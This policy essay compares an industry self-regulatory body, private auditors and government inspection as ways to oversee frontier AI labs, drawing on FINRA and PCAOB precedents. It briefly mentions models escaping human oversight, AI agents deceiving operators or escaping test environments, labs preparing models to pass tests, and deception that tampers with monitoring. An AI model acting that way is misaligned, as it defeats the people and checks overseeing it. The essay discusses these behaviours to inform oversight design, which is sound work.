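The first advantage of an industry body would be speed. FINRA can make minor changes immediately, and an AI body could likewise update a test when models became too capable for it. Hassabis suggests quarterly updates at first. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot* (2026) makes a similar argument, although the newspaper had earlier published a case for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies, arguing that they are private organisations exercising powers that belong to government.

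Thomas says a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Google adds that the body's employees could hold security clearances, which they would need to judge some cyber and weapons risks. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, considers existing government systems unsuited to detecting the dangers of advanced models or judging the labs' safeguards.

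Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government regulator industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures, but argues that in practice it grants these only to industry bodies. The PCAOB is a counterexample, because audit firms do not govern it, yet it has its own levy and its staff are outside the federal civil service. A regulator of AI labs could therefore have high pay and steady funding without giving the labs seats on its board.

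A newer argument is political. After a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of almost any federal agency at will. The president could not remove the leaders of a private board, and Thomas considers such a board the best available protection against sudden changes of policy. But the design also lets a politically controlled agency veto the board's governors, approve its budget and write rules when the board does not, so the board could slow a president's interference but not prevent it.

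### Objections from finance and national security

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …*, written for the Roosevelt Institute think tank, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for industry bodies but says they cannot replace public oversight. He worries that hurried regulation will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so compliance costs would add little to the barrier for newcomers. That addresses the worry about cost better than the one about influence, since an AI body might have only a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical broker.

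FINRA's history gives some support to both sides. It failed to stop Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and created a whistleblower office afterwards. Thomas argues that a lab could not hide among a dozen the way a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers. But Madoff was well known, having chaired the Nasdaq stock market. The SEC also missed the fraud despite repeated warnings, so the case does not show that a government regulator would have done better.

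FINRA has been loosening its supervision in 2026. It now examines some firms every six years instead of every four and tells them the schedule in advance, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. It also brought in two outside reviewers with industry ties to study its enforcement work. These changes could reflect capture by the industry or a reasonable decision to concentrate on riskier firms, and the schedule alone is not enough to tell which.

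In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a FINRA-style body could work but find serious gaps in the proposals. They compare industry funding with that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A public majority on the board only partly solves the problem, because public members' interests can shift over time.

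Their remedy is to fund standards and testing tools separately. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model, and the labs would pay for shared testing tools. Organisations with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. This goes further than Thomas's levy, which changes who pays but leaves the labs' representatives voting on the rules.

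Accounting offers a precedent for taking standard-setting away from an industry. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and Gadinis describes it as a club for its first quarter century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. Gadinis wants a similar board for AI, with independent auditors to check each lab against its standards.

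Nguyen and colleagues describe some national security problems that FINRA does not face. A test of a frontier model could reveal a new method of attack, and a body with early access to every lab's models would attract foreign spies. The body could lose much of its independence if intelligence agencies took control of its work to protect it, but dangerous abilities might go unexamined if the agencies stayed away. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the lab and which to classify.

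Nguyen and colleagues also warn that there is no settled science of testing these models. Tests become too easy, testers do not report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate can become outdated when the model changes. This weakens the argument from speed, since a body that can revise its tests every quarter may still not know what a passing score means. Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a lab's processes and its continuous monitoring than a single test result.

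A different criticism, from Tech Policy Press, is that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem by proposing special rules for national security dangers and mostly existing law for everything else. An industry body could do the same each time it chose which subjects to cover.

### Would members want their rivals scrutinised?

Thomas argues that an AI body would have a built-in reason to enforce its rules, because "[m]embers want their rivals scrutinized". Any rule costs some labs more than others, so a lab that can comply cheaply gains when the body enforces that rule against a competitor.

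Differences in labs' compliance costs can also lead to weaker rules. A lab may spend little to comply with a security rule but a lot to comply with a testing rule, while the opposite is true of its rival. Each could gain by pressing for enforcement against the other, but both might gain more by agreeing to leave both rules weak. A dozen companies that deal with one another every month could keep such an agreement more easily than 3,000 brokers could, even without stating it.

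Audit firms competed for clients too, and a bad review of a rival could have helped them win some. Yet their reviewers seldom gave modified or adverse opinions. Every reviewing firm also had to undergo review, and all of them wanted to keep the government from taking over. Those pressures explain the favorable opinions at least as plausibly as a lack of faults does, although we cannot tell from the opinions alone which explanation is right.

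Securities dealers could also have won business by undercutting one another. But in 1994 researchers found that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Members could have complained to FINRA's predecessor, which then policed the market, but the practice survived until outsiders exposed it. The SEC responded by requiring seats for the public on the predecessor's governing board.

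OpenAI and Anthropic reported failures in each other's models in 2025, but those reports carried no penalty, so they do not settle whether rival labs would enforce rules against each other. Rivalry could also lead to too much enforcement, if a lab used complaints to delay a competitor's launch. Thomas's elected industry governors would make this harder for one company to do, but would not stop several from acting together against another.

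Full-time examiners would matter more than rivalry between labs, because they could open a case without waiting for a competitor to complain. Thomas would also let the supervising agency act against a lab directly and punish the industry body for failing to enforce its rules. Those powers would work only if the labs expected the agency to use them. The SEC's threats helped make peer review compulsory for auditors, but Andersen still received a clean opinion.

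## The case for private auditors with access to the labs

Private AI auditors would see a lab's confidential records without competing with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed proposal for outside experts to verify a lab's safety and security claims, and to judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

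Like Thomas, they doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with new kinds of model. An auditor that works with several labs can also compare them and pass on good methods. They also argue that governments will already regulate AI and use it for national security, so private auditing would avoid adding to their power. They still want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

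Many of the authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in the growth of private auditing. They also credit the US and British governments' testing institutes with finding safety problems in unreleased models, which the labs then fixed.

### What an AI audit would cover

An AI audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered all of them except incidents that did little harm or involved other technology, such as self-driving cars.

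The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead readers about the lab. The lab may use a riskier model internally, with wider permissions than the public product. It may relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the auditors leave. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do harm when software lets it take many steps on its own. A thief who copies a model from a poorly guarded computer can run it without the lab's safeguards.

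Auditors would study a lab's models, the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Records of hardware use could reveal a large training run that the lab had not disclosed, and interviews could reveal a habit of cutting corners that its written policies do not show.

In the simplest audits, auditors would query a model through its ordinary programming interface. In deeper audits, they would inspect its internal workings, retrain it, and test versions without safety guardrails to learn what could happen if the guardrails failed. They would also read incident reports, internal risk assessments and meeting minutes.

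To prevent leaks, auditors could work at the lab's offices or on monitored laptops, and only some of the team would see the most sensitive material. The lab should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare its models to pass them. OpenMined, which makes software that protects both sides in this way, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

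If a lab refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it in their conclusions. Financial auditors do something similar when a client withholds evidence. Andersen's peer reviewers, however, did not count the missing Enron audits against the firm.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits by how much the auditors verify for themselves and how much they take on the lab's word. The grade, called an AI Assurance Level, measures confidence in the auditors' conclusion, so a high-level audit could still find that a lab's safeguards are poor. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

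| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited assurance | Weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through its programming interface, with some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
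| 2. Moderate assurance | Months at least, on one or more systems and the company's practices, with partial access to the models' internals, decision records and staff in several departments | Negligence, selective use of favourable test results, departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High assurance | Several years, with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
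| 4. Very high assurance | Continuous, with several audit teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records from the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it gives outsiders more than the lab's own account to rely on. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They concede that level 1 would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

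Brundage and colleagues' near-term goal is Level 2 for the most advanced labs, such as those that have had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. The newest models are the least understood, so mistakes about them could do more harm. Level 2 auditors would look beyond a single product and rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected this to become practical by mid-year if labs and auditors invested in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. Levels 3 and 4 needed further research, but Brundage and colleagues thought both were possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

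The offices, badges and laptops that Anthropic and OpenAI offered outside evaluators in September 2026 could provide much of the access that level 2 requires. Cost should not be an obstacle, since a level 2 audit might cost about as much as Enron paid Andersen in a week.

The greater weakness is that auditors at level 2 still assume the lab is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical of the rest. A lab could probably hide a training run under either of the levels recommended for now. These audits would be most useful for catching carelessness and wishful thinking, which may well be more common than deception.

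### The White House accord

The pact that President Trump previewed on 29 September 2026 includes outside audits, but little of this detail. Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities that day with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives most of the text, each company committed to four layers of control:

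- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
- **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The company brings in an independent organisation to assess whether the controls work as intended.
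- **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord leaves each company to find its own auditor. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the results or send them to the government. American law makes the audit committee of a listed company's board responsible for hiring the financial auditor, but the accord does not explicitly give the new committee the power to choose the AI auditor.

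A company that broke the commitment would face no set penalty. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and promised that within days he would name someone to oversee the agreement. By contrast, even the AICPA could expel a firm that ignored the remedies it had agreed to.

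The outside auditor's task is also narrow. An auditor who checks only whether controls work as intended could give a good report to a lab whose controls were weak by design. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge the design too.

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord also does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman would probably gain business from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the omission. Two labs could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A lab could hire a firm that had helped to design its controls and agree on a narrow set of questions, and customers might then mistake a favourable answer for an endorsement of the whole system.

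Some supporters also regard the accord as incomplete. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and said it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

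### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before Congress would require the largest labs to undergo outside assessment. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day.

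A bill would require labs above certain levels of revenue and development spending to undergo continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations", according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. These organisations would judge whether a lab's safety framework adequately reduces catastrophic risks, a more demanding question than whether existing controls work as intended. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would override state laws that place new obligations on labs in areas such as auditing and risk disclosure.

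According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, the bill would give verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without such protection, qualified organisations might refuse the work, because damages after an AI disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity would also remove a reason to be careful. Andersen was sued over its Enron audits, whereas an AI verifier that was merely negligent would have little to fear from the courts, and the main deterrent would have to be the threat of losing its licence.

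The public would also find it hard to judge the verifiers, because the bill exempts their assessment reports to the government from freedom of information requests. But the regulator would receive unredacted copies, so it could compare one verifier's work with another's.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the sponsors, proposed revisions on 19 November 2026. They would guarantee evaluators access to the labs, so that a lab could not narrow an assessment by withholding records. The government would assign the evaluators, so that a lab could not pick a lenient one. The revisions would also allow corrective orders, which could address faults short of an imminent catastrophe. Together these changes would bring private evaluation close to government inspection, although the evaluators would still be employees of private organisations.

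The bill's prospects look poor. Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A lab that hires its own auditor can look for one likely to approve of it. It can ask candidates how they would run the audit, set narrow terms, or replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Even an honest auditor would then face the same pressure to please a paying client that financial auditors face.

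The small number of labs makes this problem worse. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients, and they want level 2 auditors to have varied sources of income. An organisation that specialised in auditing frontier labs would find that difficult with only about a dozen possible clients. It could take on other work, but selling consulting to the same labs would create a new conflict of interest.

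Brundage and colleagues also expect some pressure for stricter audits. Insurers, investors and government buyers want to know which labs are safe, and they could insist on a demanding audit before doing business with a lab. Some insurers already exclude harms from AI because they cannot estimate the risk. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has good reason to distrust a lenient auditor. But the worst AI accidents would be rare, so insurers might have to wait a long time to learn which auditors had been too lenient.

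One proposed remedy is a licensing body, which could set minimum qualifications, require auditors to disclose their business ties to labs, and withdraw licences for poor work. It would need to recognise more than one kind of expertise. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance professionals know how to test a company's controls and evidence.

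The AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) recently announced a service that adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents to the reports accountants already write on companies' security controls.

Licensing would keep out the least competent auditors, but a lab could still choose the most lenient of the rest. Having the government or an independent body assign auditors to labs would prevent this. Ideally, each assignment would last a fixed term so that a lab could not get rid of a strict auditor early.

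However, whoever assigns auditors to labs gains influence over the results. A government could send a lenient auditor to a lab it favoured or a hostile one to a lab it disliked. Random selection from a list of qualified auditors would reduce that danger, but the list might be very short. Many people with the right skills have worked for a lab, and the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues want between jobs at labs and jobs at auditors would shorten the list further.

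Under pooled fees, every lab would contribute to a common fund that pays the auditors, much as public companies pay for the PCAOB through a levy. Pooling works best when auditors are also assigned to labs. It does little good if each lab still chooses its auditor, because a strict auditor would still lose the work to a lenient one. Assigning auditors without pooling fees leaves a smaller problem, because a lab could not replace its auditor but could still dispute the bill or press for fewer hours of testing.

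Brundage and colleagues call for urgent study of other ways to pay auditors, and for standard contracts that would make it harder for labs to shop around for auditors. But they insist on payment from a source other than the lab only at level 3 and above, so labs could go on paying their own auditors at levels 1 and 2, the levels Brundage and colleagues recommend for the near future.

### Who checks the auditors

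Somebody would have to license AI auditors, assign them to labs and check their work. In accounting, the PCAOB does the checking by inspecting audit firms, not the companies they audit. A similar system for AI would have labs in place of public companies, AI auditors in place of audit firms, and a new body in place of the PCAOB. The comparison between peer review and PCAOB inspection would then apply most directly to the AI auditors, who could review one another or face an outside inspector.

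Brundage and colleagues favour an outside inspector, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need final government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The accord includes no such body. The FRONTIER Act's licences would provide a basis for one if the licensing authority examined the verifiers' work as well as their qualifications.

An inspector of this kind would share one of the PCAOB's limits if it worked only from the auditor's file. It could check that the auditor had run the reported tests and drawn reasonable conclusions from them, but it would have trouble discovering a model that the lab had hidden from the auditor. To find such a model, the inspector would need some access to the lab itself, at least for a sample of audits.

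It would also need a standard to judge against. The PCAOB can fault an audit for insufficient evidence because written rules describe what financial auditors must do. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 standards for assessing frontier AI were only beginning to form, and that labs usually arranged evaluations through confidential, one-off contracts. Until there are agreed rules on how much testing is enough, an inspector could catch an AI auditor that misreported its work, but would have little basis for faulting one that did too little.

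## The case for government inspection

Supporters of government inspection want public officials to examine the labs, or at least to set the rules and direct the examiners. They argue that a serious check on a dangerous technology needs powers that no company or professional body has. A government could instead leave the labs to private auditors and inspect only the auditors, as the PCAOB does in accounting.

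### Powers that only the state has

A lab can refuse any reviewer without legal authority. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their second round of mutual testing without explanation, and either could withdraw the badges and laptops it has promised to outside evaluators. Accounting had the same problem with peer review, and the PCAOB's legal powers solved it.

A government can also stop a lab from choosing its own examiner, so the lab cannot pick a lenient one. A private auditor who finds a serious fault can only report it and hope that the lab's managers act, but a government can order a correction, fine the lab, delay a release or take a model off the market.

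Some tests involve state secrets. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know how such weapons work, and most people who know are government employees or contractors bound by secrecy laws. A test that draws this help out of a model also produces a dangerous document. According to a May 2026 announcement by the federal standards agency NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, labs frequently give the government's testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, and their agreements allow testing in classified settings.

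A statute could give some of these powers to private examiners, as Representative Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act would, and contractors can hold security clearances. The power to order a correction is harder to delegate, because the constitutional doctrine that limits FINRA would also limit a private AI auditor. Whoever examines a lab therefore needs legal backing, but the need for these powers does not settle whether the examiner should be a public employee.

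### What supporters have proposed

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the Senate. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also signed, they cited the summer's incidents of models escaping human oversight and whistleblowers' accounts. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. They did not ask for government inspectors, so private auditors with legal backing could satisfy them.

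Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must at first check labs itself, including by auditing their general safety practices, because no independent private market for this work exists yet. Officials could later hand the task to government-approved private firms while keeping the authority to act themselves.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-point AI safety framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that labs complied. A committee aide suggested that government experts would test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon,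 while outside testers might be better at finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Cantwell left enforcement open, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties.

Three members of the House, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, promised "an outside set of eyes" to check the labs' work, but the sponsors did not say in their announcement who would do the checking. They were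 still collecting comments before writing the bill.

Only one of the recent proposals comes close to full government inspection. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place a team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development. Their remit would be limited to national security. Federal agencies would first publish a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, for the examiners to use as a standard.

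Resident examiners could object to a weak test before a release, when the lab could still repeat it, whereas PCAOB inspectors mainly read the files of finished audits. The examiners would also work every day beside the people they were judging, which could make them better informed but less willing to be strict.

None of these proposals is law, and the states' experience is not encouraging for supporters. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state AI bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed and that more modest ones, close to existing industry practice, had passed.

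### When a government should do the checking itself

Governments divide the work of auditing with private firms in many dangerous industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems to see where public bodies do the work themselves. The systems cover the certification of aircraft, radio devices and medical software; audits of company accounts; the monitoring of risky securities; large online platforms; and cybersecurity in nuclear plants, electricity grids and government contractors. All are American except the system for online platforms, which is from the EU.

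They rated each industry on how severe and uncertain its risks were, how much it cost to verify a firm's claims, how sensitive the information needed for this was, how concentrated its market was, and how rare the auditors' skills were. The measures were rough. For example, they used salary to measure how rare a skill was, and counted a nuclear cybersecurity analyst's $122,000 as medium.

Public bodies have tended to do more of the auditing where the danger was greater and there were fewer firms. In nuclear cybersecurity, officials and the plant's own staff both collect evidence, but only the officials judge it. Private parties do most of the auditing for radio devices and company accounts, where there are many more firms, the possible harm is lower and the information is less sensitive.

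From these cases Stein and colleagues drew a procedure with three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risk is severe or poorly understood, the claims are costly to verify or the information is sensitive, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. A firm may choose its own auditor only where people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
2. Work out who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. A large number of audits that need no sensitive information favours private auditors.
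3. Pick the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

Suppose the risk is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the lab, and nobody can estimate its likelihood well. A thorough tester would attack a version of the model without safeguards and record what it revealed. The audit is therefore critical, and the lab should not hire the tester.

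The answer at the second step is less comfortable. Only a handful of labs build such models, so a government team could keep up with the number of tests. But it would need biologists who understand dangerous pathogens as well as engineers who can draw out everything a model can do, and governments are short of the engineers. For these tests, Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, government-appointed experts and senior lab staff.

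They reach a different conclusion about audits of a lab's risk management, which are closer to what accounting's peer reviewers did. They would leave these audits, and most security audits, to private firms under public oversight, because auditors in other industries already do similar work and would seldom see information that could harm the public. They make the most careful argument for government testing of models, yet they argue against having government employees inspect a lab's safety practices.

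Their first step gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. It lets a firm choose its auditor only if the test is standardised, and frontier AI still lacks settled standards. An examiner investigating why a model escaped from its test environment has no established checklist to work from. Until better standards exist, the procedure seems to favour a government-appointed auditor, even for governance.

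Stein and colleagues also described how governments divided the work in the nine cases without measuring how well the division turned out. They assumed that a system works when it suits the conditions of its industry. Private auditing of company accounts suits its industry by their criteria, yet Congress still had to create the PCAOB after Enron and WorldCom.

### What three governments can do now

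Governments already have bodies that test frontier models, but their legal powers differ a great deal.

| | US testing center (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | No | No | Yes |
| Enter a lab's premises | No | No | No such power in the rules on general-purpose models |
| Test before release | By agreement | By agreement | No routine test or approval, but it can require access to evaluate a model |
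| Order a correction | No | No | Yes, including withdrawal from the market |
| Penalty for refusal | None | None | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American body is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name reflects the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but lists no power to compel a lab to do anything.

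Labs have still cooperated. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had just added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements. In return, a lab gets free expert testing and the goodwill of officials who can make trouble for it in other ways, as the export controls of June 2026 showed. Labs could become less willing to cooperate if a test threatened to delay an important product.

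President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second channel for testing but did not make it compulsory. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a law firm's summary, notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or clearance before release. The order has the National Security Agency (NSA) lead a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The White House finalised the framework for voluntary testing in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so the public could not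 judge the arrangement either.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. It appears to have no statutory power over labs, so it depends on their agreement, and this has caused difficulties. In a list of cases where a lack of staff, skill or access held back official auditing, Stein and colleagues cite a 2024 Politico article whose headline said Big Tech was "not playing ball" with the prime minister's AI safety plans. The institute has since tested models jointly with its American counterpart.

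The EU is the exception. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to demand documents and any further information it needs to judge whether a general-purpose model complies. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission's AI Office is investigating a risk on a European scale, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Its power to fine developers of these models took effect only on 2 August 2026, so there is little record of enforcement to judge it by.

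### Testing a model and inspecting a lab

If a tester found that a model helps users break into computer systems, an inspector would want to know whether the lab's own staff had seen the same result, whom they told, and why managers released the model anyway. To find out, the inspector would need the access to internal records and staff that Brundage and colleagues want for private auditors, and would work much as PCAOB inspectors do.

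Reviewing a lab's procedures and testing its models both matter because each can miss what the other finds. A lab with careful procedures can still build a model with an ability that nobody predicted. A lab can also be careless with its next model after the latest one passes every test, and a tester who sees only finished models will find out too late.

The American government does almost none of this inspection. NIST's list of CAISI's recent work includes assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, advice on how labs should prepare for and respond to incidents, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. It includes no inspection of a lab's safety practices, and CAISI has no authority to check whether labs follow its advice. The UK institute's agreements with labs also focus on testing models and their safeguards.

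The AI Office comes closest to inspecting labs. Most of the large labs have signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to send the office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models. Officials can ask for more if a report seems to lack detail. But the office is checking only what a lab has written about itself. Under the rules on general-purpose models, officials cannot visit a lab and compare its reports with what its staff do, and a lab that broke its own policies would be unlikely to report it.

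Making tests compulsory would not fill this gap, and might not even guarantee that they take place. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block their release. A developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline, so the requirement would bind labs only if the agency had enough staff to keep up.

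### Can a government hire the experts?

Thomas objects to a government regulator mainly because civil service pay is far too low to attract good AI engineers. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI, with up to a dozen working on a single threat in the most demanding tests. They scaled the estimate to an industry worth $25 billion in 2024 and call it a first approximation, since the need for audits does not necessarily grow with revenue.

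The American government is far from having the capacity to inspect AI labs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November the center was "tiny" and had no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must rebuild its expertise now if it is to act on AI at all.

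But Congress can lift the limits on pay by placing inspectors outside the civil service, as it did with the PCAOB's staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the PCAOB's board set salaries comparable to private-sector pay, and Congress could give an AI inspectorate the same freedom along with full legal powers.

The cost would be bearable. At Thomas's figure of $1 million each, two hundred engineers would cost $200 million a year, about 15 percent of FINRA's budget. Recruitment might still be harder than it was for the PCAOB, because AI labs, unlike audit firms, offer their staff shares that could multiply in value within a few years. Engineers who planned to return to a lab might also hesitate to offend a future employer.

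The government could also use outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres are private organisations that work mainly for the government. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI labs. For narrower tasks, the government can have a company build the test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale published a test of chemistry risks in October through a partnership with CAISSI.

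Pay is a much bigger obstacle to testing models than to inspecting practices. Drawing out a new model's hidden abilities takes some of the rarest skills in the industry. Security specialists and experienced investigators, with a few engineers to explain the records, can check whether a lab investigated an incident, restricted access to its models or followed its own release policy. Governments already employ such people to examine banks and nuclear plants, so they could begin inspecting labs' practices before they work out how to hire top AI engineers.

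## Which system finds more faults

PCAOB inspectors reported more faults than peer reviewers did, according to the results both groups published. But these counts don't show how many faults either group missed.

### The published counts

Lennox and Pittman collected 1,982 peer review reports from 1997 to 2007 and 545 PCAOB inspection reports from 2005 to 2007.

| | Peer reviews | PCAOB inspections |
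|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,982 | 545 |
| Clean (unmodified) grade | 1,918 (96.8%) | No grades |
| Modified | 54 (2.7%) | No grades |
| Adverse | 10 (0.5%) | No grades |
| Reports listing no weakness | 1,018 (51.4%) | 250 (45.9%) |
| Average weaknesses per report | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| Average weaknesses in audit work alone | 0.65 | 1.34 |

The share of reports that listed no weakness differed by less than six percentage points between peer review and inspection. Although 96.8 percent of peer reviews gave a clean grade, nearly half of those clean grades came with a letter listing weaknesses, so that figure is not comparable to the 45.9 percent of inspections that found no weakness.

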